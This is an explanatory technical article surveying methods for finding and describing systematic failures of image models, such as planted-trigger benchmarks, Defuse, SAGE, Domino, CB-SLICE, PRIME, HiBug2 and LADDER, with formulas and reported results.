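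Even so, these tools compare well with saliency methods, a popular alternative that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger patch. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures how the answer changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

Finding natural bugs is probably harder than this test. Planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, and the researchers gave the tools the wrong label to aim for. According to the 2022 description of SNAFUE, its candidate pictures also included four planted triggers. A developer looking for an unknown bug cannot be sure that the candidates include its cause.

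The 2024 contest added four secret triggers, all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Using SNAFUE, a user found only the spoon, but two of the five entries identified all four. One was an improved feature-level attack, which also set a new record on the original benchmark. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the other, which searches with words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to turn each word into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then measures how strongly a small step in that direction raises the score of the target class. Both entries compared the network with one that had no planted triggers, but a developer looking for a natural bug usually has no such bug-free copy. Style triggers remained hard to find.

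### Finding regions of failure with Defuse

Each of these attacks starts from a chosen wrong answer. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) instead look for groups of similar errors. Their method uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture into a short code (10 or 15 numbers for the datasets they tested) and a decoder network redraws the picture from that code.

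1. **Identification.** Encode every training picture, add a little random noise to the code, and decode it. If the classifier's answer for the new picture differs from the original label, store the picture as a likely error.
2. **Distillation.** Cluster the codes of these errors, letting the algorithm determine the number of clusters. People then label ten pictures from each cluster. If the classifier gets more than half of them wrong, the cluster counts as a misclassification region.
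3. **Correction.** Generate 256 new pictures from each region, give them all the label that people chose for the region, and continue training the classifier on these and the original data.

The correction step minimises L(original data) + λ·L(region pictures), where L is the usual training loss and λ sets how much the generated region pictures count. One label covers the whole region, so people do not have to label each picture.

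Slack and colleagues tested Defuse on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs. They measured the accuracy on each region with another 256 generated pictures:

| Dataset | Regions found | Region accuracy before | Region accuracy after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
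| SVHN | 6 | 31.2% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| German signs | 8 | 27.8% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

The clustering seems to matter. Training on individually labelled errors instead gave a region accuracy of only 58.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on SVHN.

Some of the errors could be serious, such as 50 km/h signs classified as 80 km/h. The repair raised the error rate on ordinary traffic signs from 1.3% to 2.3%. The high accuracies within the regions are also weak evidence of accuracy on other pictures, because the training and test pictures came from the same narrow clusters. Some of the pictures were ambiguous. For house numbers inside the regions, an average of only 67% of annotators chose the most popular label, compared with 83% outside them.

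Defuse does not describe the regions in words, so someone has to look at the examples and notice, for instance, that they are thin sixes that the classifier labels as ones.

### Adversarial search in text-to-image models

When the model under test generates images, a classifier can check them. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier this way to test diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Its method, SAGE, searches for prompts and starting noise that produce images without the requested object.

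SAGE's search for prompts begins with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat". A language model proposes next words. SAGE then uses gradients to look for a word embedding that stays close to one of the proposals but makes the cat disappear from the generated image. It adds the nearest real word to the prompt and repeats the process up to ten times. Without the language model, the search would tend to find embeddings that correspond to no real word.

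Some of the resulting prompts identify the content that causes the failure. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually drew "a photo of a cat and fish" well, but when "and" was replaced with "fighting", 97% of the images had no cat. With "tracking" in a prompt about a cat and bears, the cat was missing from 96%. Comparing the two versions of a prompt isolates the effect of the changed word, much as pasting a traffic light into an image isolates the effect of that object.

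SAGE also found regions of starting noise in which every sample produced a similarly distorted image, and others that gave natural-looking backgrounds without the requested object. For five object categories that SAGE had identified as fragile, random noise produced an unrelated image 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% in version 1.5 and 50.5% in GLIDE, an older model. Liu and colleagues found that the background-only regions were also smallest in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and largest in GLIDE. Such regions can help estimate how often a model fails, but users do not choose the noise, so they cannot use these regions to decide which requests to avoid.

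A search of this kind may find errors in the classifier that checks the images instead of errors in the generator. For example, the generator may draw a recognisable cat that the classifier misses. Liu and colleagues therefore combined several classifiers, including one trained only on the outlines of objects. In a small comparison, people confirmed 32.5% of the failures found without the outline classifier and 77.5% of those found with it.

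### Searching with named features

More recent methods search over features that already have names. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines 758 things with 437 attributes to form prompts such as "a jumping dog". It generates 25 images for each prompt and checks them with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. If "dog" alone fails, the program skips all longer prompts about dogs, so it reports the shortest combination that causes a failure.

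The search found over 247,000 failing combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and almost 440,000 for the newer SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo failed on only 91 of the 758 things without attributes, compared with 162 for the older model, so the program tested more of its longer prompts. Its larger total therefore does not show that it is worse. Chen and colleagues count a prompt as failing if fewer than 80% of the checks are correct. By this standard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 84% of the prompts tested with one attribute, so falling below the threshold is not enough to identify an error slice.

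*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that interpret camera images. It starts with a rule, for example that a car should not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An image editor then changes one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. If the model breaks the rule, a vision-language model compares the two images and names what changed. The program groups these answers. In the next round, it applies only the most common changes to the original images, to test whether each change alone is enough to cause the failure.

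In a driving example, changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures. Teal was not on the team's original list, so the method can find features that nobody proposed. In images from Mars, adding a dust storm made a model miss large rocks. The results depend on the editor changing only the intended feature. In some edited driving scenes, the rule may no longer have applied, so a change in the model's output may not have been an error.

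## Grouping errors and naming what each group shares

Developers can also look for the causes of failure in a model's existing mistakes, without generating or editing any pictures. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that looks for error slices in labelled images when nobody has specified the relevant attributes. It takes the images, their correct labels and information about the model's performance on each. The model should not have trained on these images, because a network often fits its training images almost perfectly and makes few mistakes on them.

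A useful slice has a high error rate and is coherent, meaning its members share one concept that a person can name. The examples with the highest loss are all failures, but they may have nothing else in common. For instance, *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) found that a sentiment classifier's worst errors on a set of Amazon reviews were almost all reviews whose star rating contradicted the text. Clustering by content alone can produce coherent groups, but the model may do well on all of them.

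### Clustering without words

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE, which divides each class into clusters using embeddings from the tested model's second-to-last layer. They expect error slices to show up in these embeddings because the model computes its answer from them. If two kinds of image had the same distribution in the embedding space, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the two kinds are at least partly separated in that space, and a larger gap means a clearer separation.

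A clustering algorithm may still fail to find the separation. Standard algorithms often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subclasses with low accuracy. GEORGE therefore looks for more clusters than seem necessary, then discards the spurious ones.

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, does not divide up the whole space. It looks for one region where the model's average loss is high:

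maximise over μ and τ: Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, where kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0) and Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Here xᵢ is the embedding of example i and ℓᵢ is the model's loss on it. The weight kᵢ is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 further away, at a rate set by τ. The minimum size S stops the region from shrinking to the single example with the highest loss. For images, the team set S to 2% of the dataset. To find more regions, the program lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

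For a model that predicted perceived gender from photos of faces, successive searches found faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow. For the English sentiment classifier, the first search found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. People had to work out these descriptions by looking through the photos or listing unusually frequent words. The results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset were more ambiguous.

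### How Domino groups and names errors

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, automates the naming as well:

1. **Embed.** Compute an embedding of every image in a shared image-text space such as CLIP's.
2. **Slice.** Group images that lie close together and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake.
3. **Describe.** Find the phrase whose embedding best matches what distinguishes the group.

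The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if they came from a fixed number of hidden slices. Each slice has a size, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the tested model's predictions. Domino looks for the slices that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in slice j, and γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embeddings.

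The program alternates between calculating the probability that each image belongs to each slice and using these probabilities to update the slices.

Suppose a car detector has missed a photo of a race car, and the photo could belong to slice A or slice B, which are equally large. The photo's embedding fits slice A better, since its density is 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B. Cars make up 90% of both slices, so the label does not favour either. But the detector predicts "not a car" for only 10% of slice A and 80% of slice B.

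- With γ = 0, only the embedding counts. Slice B gets 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 33% of the photo.
- With γ = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 for slice A and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216 for slice B. Slice B now gets 0.216 / 0.270, or 80%.

A higher γ therefore favours slices with many errors, possibly at the expense of coherence. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, which in this example would assign almost all of the photo to slice B. The effect is usually less extreme, because densities in a 128-dimensional space can also differ by many powers of ten. They advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the model does not perform badly on them.

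Domino's formula includes labels and predictions separately, so a slice tends to contain only one type of mistake, such as missed cars. Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be the same for a missed car and a false alarm. Domino fits 25 slices, many of which may contain mostly correct predictions, and returns those whose predictions differ most from their labels.

To name a slice, Domino gives each candidate phrase t a score:

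score(t) = t · (average embedding of the slice − average embedding of its most common class)

The phrase with the highest score becomes the description. Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of race cars might be "car", which describes the whole class. Subtracting the average car embedding leaves the direction in which race cars differ from other cars. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that Domino found such a slice in an ImageNet classifier, along with the car interiors. It notes that a Formula 1 broadcaster would care about the race cars, while a self-driving car company may not mind if its model misses photos of car interiors.

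The description can only be as good as the list of candidates. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. This list cannot produce "white cats on grass", because each candidate adds only one word to "a photo of". For celebrity photos, a language model filled the gaps in thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". For chest X-rays, the candidates were 159,830 texts from physicians' reports.

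### Testing Domino on 1,235 models

Measuring how often a method misses an error slice requires knowing which slices exist. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained 1,235 models on data they had altered so that each model would fail on a known slice. 984 models classified everyday images, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. They made some slices rare, at 1% to 10% of a class. For others, they correlated the label with another attribute, at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8, or mislabeled 1% to 30% of a subclass.

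Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because a trained model can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and Domino may have returned those instead. The team checked this with simulated models whose other errors were random, and the methods often scored higher on them.

For everyday images, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 34.7% of the settings with rare slices, 41.0% of those with correlations and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. The published summary figure of 35% matches the lowest of these. The right name was among the top ten phrases in about half of the settings, so it helps to read several of the suggested phrases, although the correct one is often missing.

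Sorting the images into the cells of the confusion matrix, a table of correct labels against predicted ones, is much simpler than Domino and did better on slices caused by correlations. For example, the necktie detector had learned to rely on eyeglasses, so many of its false alarms are images of people with glasses, and the cell "no tie, predicted tie" is already close to the error slice.

This exception matters because correlation slices made up 706 of the 1,235 settings. A developer who suspects a spurious cue should probably look at the confusion matrix first. Its cells have no descriptions, but the developer could apply Domino's naming rule to them.

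Domino's grouping step is more useful for rare content and wrong labels, where the errors may be scattered among other mistakes of the same type. The comparison used precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. For rare and wrongly labelled slices in everyday images, Domino averaged 0.639, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next-best method, when both used the same embeddings.

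### Which embedding to use

GEORGE and Spotlight normally use the tested model's own embeddings. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used such embeddings in Domino's grouping step, precision-at-10 on everyday images was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with CLIP. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A model has to represent eyeglasses to rely on them, but it may not represent a rare kind of content clearly enough for clustering if it has never learned that content.

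CLIP's training on text does not seem to explain the improvement on trained image classifiers, because BiT, a network trained only on images, did just as well on them. On the simulated models, however, CLIP was ahead by 9 percentage points. For everyday photos, the main benefit of a shared embedding for images and text may therefore be that it can be used to name what each group shares.

In specialised fields, the embedding has to be trained on suitable data. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the team trained embeddings on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. On simulated models, the best of these reached a precision-at-10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. For recordings of brain activity, an embedding trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for one trained without text.

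*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead groups test errors by the training examples that most influenced them. Two mistakes belong together if they seem to come from the same training data, even if the images look different.

Slices can be incoherent even when the embedding is good. Chen and colleagues attribute many incoherent slices to entangled embeddings, which mix different attributes. A cluster may then combine a background, a colour and a pose that are largely unrelated.

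Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, try to improve coherence by measuring it directly. They link every image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and call a slice compact if its members have many links to each other. Their method, MCSD, then gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

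Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. λ sets how much compactness counts, n is the number of images, and α caps the fraction of them that the slice can contain. An image with a moderate loss can therefore enter the slice if it has many neighbours there, while an isolated mistake is more likely to stay out.

On the public version of the Domino benchmark, this gave higher precision-at-10 for all three types of slice:

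| Type of slice | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare content | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

MCSD needs only the loss on each example, so it also works for tasks such as detecting objects in traffic scenes. Like Spotlight, it does not describe the groups it finds. Its measure of coherence is also indirect, because images can be close neighbours for reasons nobody can describe.

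### Separating right from wrong with one direction

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replace the clusters with a single boundary for each class. They take CLIP embeddings of held-out images and train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier, to separate the images the tested model gets right from those it gets wrong:

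h(x) = w · x + b

If h(x) is negative, the SVM predicts that the model will misclassify image x. The vector w is perpendicular to the SVM's boundary, so moving an image against w makes it look more like a typical mistake. Because the boundary is flat, the SVM can learn only simple patterns that many errors share. Its accuracy on unseen images indicates how consistent the pattern is. In experiments with face photos, strengthening a planted correlation raised this accuracy.

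To describe the direction, they compare each candidate caption c with a general caption r for the class:

d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

For example, if r is "a photo of a cat" and c is "a photo of a white cat on the grass", the difference d represents only the added details. The caption with the most negative h(d) describes the failure. Domino instead describes the average image in a group, which may have features unrelated to the errors.

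The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Jain and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on photos of four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the evaluation data but 89% of the images the SVM flagged as likely mistakes. The SVM selected these groups more consistently than Domino or the tested model's own confidence did.

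In this test, the SVM learned from a set with equal numbers of old and young men and women. A developer who does not know that gender matters could not build such a set on purpose. The team repeated the test with a set as unbalanced as the training data. This left fewer mistakes on the minority groups to learn from, but the SVM still picked up the correlation.

The captions are informative but can mislead. The top caption for errors on old faces was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", although every image in that class was labeled "old". The caption correctly identifies women as the group at risk, but the word "young" probably reflects how CLIP embeds these faces. A developer who ignored the class label would therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

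For the same model, Domino's suggestions included "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of a satisfied man", which also point to gender, but less directly. The candidate lists may explain part of the difference. Jain and colleagues built fewer than 300 captions from CelebA's attributes, while Domino chose from a much larger and less orderly set of phrases.

They also tested the method on rare content. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with twenty broad classes, they removed 75% of the training images of one subclass from each broad class, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The top caption named the depleted subclass in 80% of cases. Each broad class had only five possible captions, so a random choice would have been right 20% of the time.

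The failures in the remaining tests occurred naturally. In a classifier trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, the method identified white cats on grass and black dogs as difficult. In an ImageNet classifier, it linked difficulty to the colour of a red wolf's coat and to whether a person was holding a tench, a kind of fish. The team also used the captions to generate new training images.

Jain and colleagues used chest X-rays from CXR14, the collection behind the chest-drain example, to examine a model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Among patients without an effusion, the images that the SVM flagged were darker and blurrier than the others. Many were taken with the X-rays passing through the patient from front to back. The usual back-to-front view is clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand.

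Of the images without an effusion, 38% were taken front-to-back, but these made up 55% of the model's errors on images without an effusion and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. The model may therefore treat signs of the position as evidence of illness. A table of errors by position would have revealed most of this pattern, since the share among the flagged images is only slightly higher than the share among the errors. The method was useful because it drew attention to an attribute that a developer might not have thought to check.

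Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several important failure modes, but their method captures only the most prominent one. A car detector might miss race cars for one reason and car interiors for another. A single flat boundary would have to put both kinds of mistake on the same side, and its direction might describe neither well, whereas Domino can put them in separate slices.

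### Whether the names reflect the model's reasoning

In both Domino and the method of Jain and colleagues, the tested model supplies only the prediction for each image, while a second model, CLIP, supplies the embeddings and the words. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such a description has no direct connection to how the tested model reached its answer, so it may name the wrong cause. It may also repeat the second model's biases. They compared two methods' explanations for errors on photos of women. Domino's keywords included "man", and a caption-based method suggested "native".

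The objection matters most when a developer wants to know the cause of a failure. A description such as "stop signs in snow" can correctly predict where a model will fail even if CLIP chose the words. But the model might be failing because of low contrast, in which case adding snowy photos would only partly fix the problem.

Working independently of the tested model also has advantages. Domino needs only the model's predictions, so a customer can use it on a commercial system whose inner workings are secret. And as the comparison of embeddings showed, the tested model's own embeddings can work poorly for finding content the model has failed to learn.

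### Grouping errors by the model's own concepts

Konforti and colleagues avoid the second model by testing concept bottleneck models, a different kind of network that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. To tell water birds from land birds, such a model might predict "medium size", "black bill" and "lake". A developer can change one of these concept predictions by hand (an intervention) and see how the predicted label changes.

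Their method, CB-SLICE, uses interventions both to select the concepts and to explain the slices:

1. **Find the concepts behind the errors.** For every misclassified image, set each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measure how much the label probabilities change. For each class, keep the ten concepts with the largest average effect.
2. **Group the errors.** Cluster the misclassified images by the network's predictions for these concepts. Two extra terms in the loss favour slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
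3. **Name the slice.** Change each concept again and measure how much this affects the probability that an image belongs to the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords.

The score for concept i in the first step is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the concept, and ŷ is its original distribution over the labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same.

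Suppose the network wrongly predicts "medium size" for a land bird, and setting this concept to "absent" would lower the probability of "water bird" from 80% to 30%. The divergence is about 0.58. If the network was 60% sure of the concept, the change contributes 0.4 × 0.58, or 0.23, to the score. If it was 99% sure, the change contributes only 0.006. The score therefore gives little weight to correcting confident mistakes, although these may be especially worth finding. Averaging over many errors reduces the problem if the network is less certain about some of them.

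Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error slices. One was MNIST-Sum, in which the network adds two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. Most pairs of ones in the training data were red, and pairs of twos were rare. The table gives the results for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. "Purity" is the share of images in a discovered slice that belong to the matching known slice.

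| Dataset | Known error slices | Precision-at-10, Domino | Precision-at-10, CB-SLICE | Purity, Domino | Purity, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land, land birds on water | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of ones not in red, pairs of twos | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

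CB-SLICE also did better than GEORGE and Spotlight, except that GEORGE matched its precision on MetaShift when the two parts of the network were trained one after the other. Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from using only misclassified images, as Konforti and colleagues note. Leaving out the correctly classified images can make the groups much purer. For example, the Waterbirds validation set has 3,696 photos, of which 44 show water birds on land. If an ordinary clustering algorithm divides all the photos into four equal groups, those 44 can make up at most 5% of any group. Giving every method only the errors would show more clearly how much the concepts help.

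The keywords can show that an obvious explanation is incomplete. In one slice, the network mistook land birds in front of a lake for water birds. CB-SLICE attributed the errors mainly to wrong predictions of "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label were water birds, so the mistaken size together with the lake pushed the network towards the wrong answer. The lake alone does not explain the errors, because the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

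CB-SLICE can also distinguish a wrongly predicted concept from a rare combination of correctly predicted ones. In one slice of MNIST-Sum, the network misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave 5 as the sum instead of 6. More varied examples of the digit 3 might help. In another slice, the network recognised both ones in a pair that was not red but still gave the wrong sum, because that combination was rare in its training data. More pairs of ones in colours other than red might help in this case, but more pictures of single ones would not.

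These explanations apply only to the concept bottleneck model, which may fail where an ordinary network succeeds. In the team's experiments, an ordinary network classified 95.6% of blond men in CelebA correctly, compared with 69.8% for the jointly trained concept bottleneck model. By the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, blond men were an error slice for the concept bottleneck model but not for the ordinary network. On dogs indoors, the accuracies were 76.0% and 42.0%, respectively. A developer who wants to understand an ordinary network therefore cannot assume that CB-SLICE's findings apply to it. Konforti and colleagues point out that a concept bottleneck can be built on top of an existing network and that the gap in performance is narrowing.

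The method also needs labels for all the relevant concepts. People had labelled the concepts in Waterbirds and CelebA, but the team used CLIP to label those in MetaShift, so a second model still influenced the MetaShift explanations. CB-SLICE cannot name a concept that is missing from its set. For example, if the only concepts were the conditions recorded in CXR14, its keywords could not include the chest drain.

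## Proposing descriptions first and testing each against the model

A developer can also skip the clustering and start by writing a list of candidate descriptions, then find the images that fit each one and measure the model's accuracy on them. If the accuracy is clearly lower than on the rest of the class, the candidate becomes a failure description. Every group has a name from the start, and its members share the named property as long as the matching works. However, the method can only find failures that the list describes, and a long list will produce false alarms.

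### Why neighbours may not share a name

In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) argue for proposing descriptions first because images that lie close together in an embedding space need not share any property that a person can name. They tested this on CelebA, where each celebrity photo has labels for 40 attributes, by measuring distances in CLIP's embedding space. Two photos that shared at least five attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time. The figure would be 50% if distance had nothing to do with the attributes, so the embedding does reflect them, but loosely.

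They also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen photos and found that, on average, only 2.9 attributes appeared in at least 80% of the neighbours. Searching by attribute instead, they could find 50 photos that shared about 7.6 attributes with the chosen one. So a cluster of neighbours is likely to include images that do not fit any detailed description of the others.

### Finding the smallest harmful combination

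PRIME works on one class at a time:

1. **Tag the images.** A tagging network called the Recognize Anything Model lists what each image shows, such as "grass", "zoo" or "walking". The program drops rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class.
2. **Try the combinations.** For every combination of up to four tags, find the images that have all of them and measure the model's accuracy.
3. **Keep the harmful ones.** A combination S counts as a failure if it has enough images (30 in the main experiment) and meets two conditions:

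A(S) ≤ A(class) − a

A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b, for every tag t in S

Here A is the accuracy and a is the required drop, set to 30 percentage points. The second condition excludes superfluous tags by requiring accuracy to rise by at least b when any one tag is left out. The team set b to 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for combinations of four.

In one example, a classifier recognised 86% of apes but only 42% of black apes hanging from a branch. Its accuracy was 69% to 73% on new images with any one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", about 55% on those with any two, and 41% on those with all three. A method that tested only single tags would have greatly underestimated the problem.

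On Living17, a set of 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes, the search found 132 failing combinations in less than five minutes. Some need a closer look. For example, in the class "cat", accuracy was 60% on pictures tagged "Bengal tiger" and "grass". Either the tagging network mistook striped cats for tigers, or some of the pictures show real tigers with the wrong label, and the two problems need different fixes.

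To compare PRIME's descriptions with Domino's, Rezaei and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar each description was to the images in its group. A good description should have a high average similarity, little variation between images, and higher similarity to images in the group than to other images of the same class. PRIME did better on all three measures. For foxes, Domino's descriptions included "a photo of the arctic" but also "a photo of the titanic sinking", while PRIME identified foxes in dry grass and white foxes in a zoo.

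PRIME has a built-in advantage on these measures because it selects images by the same tags that form the description. Domino also has one because it chooses phrases by their fit in CLIP's embedding space. The method of Jain and colleagues scored slightly better than PRIME on CelebA, using a detailed vocabulary that people had compiled for that dataset.

### Generating attributes for the task

A tagging network lists what is in a picture, whether or not it matters for the task. *HiBug* instead has ChatGPT suggest attributes related to the task and uses vision-language models to find which of these are common among images that the model being tested handles poorly. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) found in *HiBug2* that *HiBug* could give an attribute inconsistent values. For "age", the values included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices.

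HiBug2 asks a multimodal GPT model for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. It looks for gaps and biases in the data by showing the GPT model pairs of images from the dataset and asking how they differ. It looks for difficulties inherent in the task by asking, for example, which properties could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. It then fixes a list of values for each attribute and labels every image with one value from each list.

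HiBug2 next lists the slices, starting with single attributes. It drops any slice with fewer than ten images and builds longer descriptions only from those that remain. For example, it combines "white, sitting" and "white, indoors" into "white, sitting, indoors". It can ignore longer descriptions of a dropped slice because adding an attribute never adds images. If only nine images show a white, sitting bear, then at most nine show a white, sitting bear indoors. HiBug2 cannot prune by accuracy in the same way because accuracy may rise or fall with each added attribute.

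The shortcut made the search about 115 times faster for three attributes and 510 times faster for four. Assigning the values takes far longer than searching, about 30 minutes for 10,000 images with 50 parallel queries, but developers only have to do it once per dataset and can then test any number of models.

Chen, Zhao and Xu tested three classifiers on five kinds of bear. With three attributes per slice and a required drop of 20 points, they found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another image-text model. For example, ResNet18 had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears. Each slice contains at least ten of about 4,250 images, so many images must belong to several of ResNet18's slices, and the 1,086 slices don't represent 1,086 separate faults.

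Four object detectors had 86% of their worst tenth of slices in common on average, but the three bear classifiers had only 31%. The team concludes that the detectors perform poorly on inherently difficult scenes, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data.

HiBug2 can also predict error slices that the validation images do not cover. It can replace one value in a known error slice with the most similar value of the same attribute, or ask GPT to propose difficult combinations without any information about the model. The table shows how far performance on the predicted slices fell below the overall level:

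| Way of predicting | Bear classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a value | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

For the bears, neither average reaches the 20-point drop the team requires for an error slice, so the predictions are better used as a guide to which images to collect next than as findings.

Chen, Zhao and Xu compared HiBug2's descriptions with Domino's only by example. For a picture of a van, Domino gave "van" or "delivery", while HiBug2 also recorded that the van was white, undamaged and fully visible in front of a cluttered background. The researchers note that the field has no standard evaluation, partly because people name the same group of images in different ways.

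### Deriving hypotheses from text

Lists of attributes can still miss specialised content, such as the chest drain. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, take their candidates from existing text, such as radiologists' reports. The reports do not have to belong to the images under test:

1. Translate the classifier's own embedding of each image into a shared image-text space.
2. For one class, subtract the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. The difference represents what the model's successes have and its mistakes lack.
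3. Retrieve the sentences that best match this difference, 100 for medical images and 200 for others.
4. Have a language model, GPT-4o, read the sentences and propose attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, it also writes several test sentences.
5. Score every image by its similarity to the test sentences. If the images with low scores have an error rate at least 10 points above that of the class, they form an error slice.

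For pneumothorax in CXR14, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and GPT-4o proposed chest tubes as an attribute. The classifier was right on about 98% of the cases with a tube and 31% of those without. The method also avoids CLIP's difficulty with negation, because it looks for images that match "chest tube" poorly instead of searching for "no chest tube".

The gap between 98% and 31% may be exaggerated. LADDER, rather than a radiologist, labels which images show a tube, using the classifier's own embedding. It also selects sentences that match the difference between right and wrong answers. An image that the classifier gets wrong may therefore receive a low score even if a tube is present. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the problem exists because their drains were labelled by hand, although they studied a different network.

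A language model can also describe relations that single tags cannot express. In an artificial dataset where a yellow box always stood to the left of a red one in one class, LADDER identified the boxes' relative position as the cue. When LADDER gave GPT-4o patient records instead of reports, it found a 19.5-point gap in a mammogram classifier between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. The results depend on the quality of the text. On chest X-rays, real reports worked better than descriptions written by a model. LADDER also uses the hypotheses to retrain the classifier.

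### Hypotheses about regions of an image

An object detector marks each object with a box, so in one street scene it can find five bicycles and miss a sixth. Labeling the whole image a failure hides the cause, because the label also covers the five bicycles that were found. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) therefore ties each hypothesis to a region of the image.

The hypotheses come from two places. A language model reads a description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model also describes regions from the dataset, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. For every region u and hypothesis h, the program then asks a vision-language model whether h is true of u and computes a score:

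c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw values that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no" before converting them into probabilities. If they are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88.

A hypothesis passes if the detector makes more errors as the score rises. The program considers only regions with a score above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This removes some plausible hypotheses, such as "very distant cars", which showed no consistent trend. However, a window may contain as few as five regions, and the steepest of many lines can be steep by chance.

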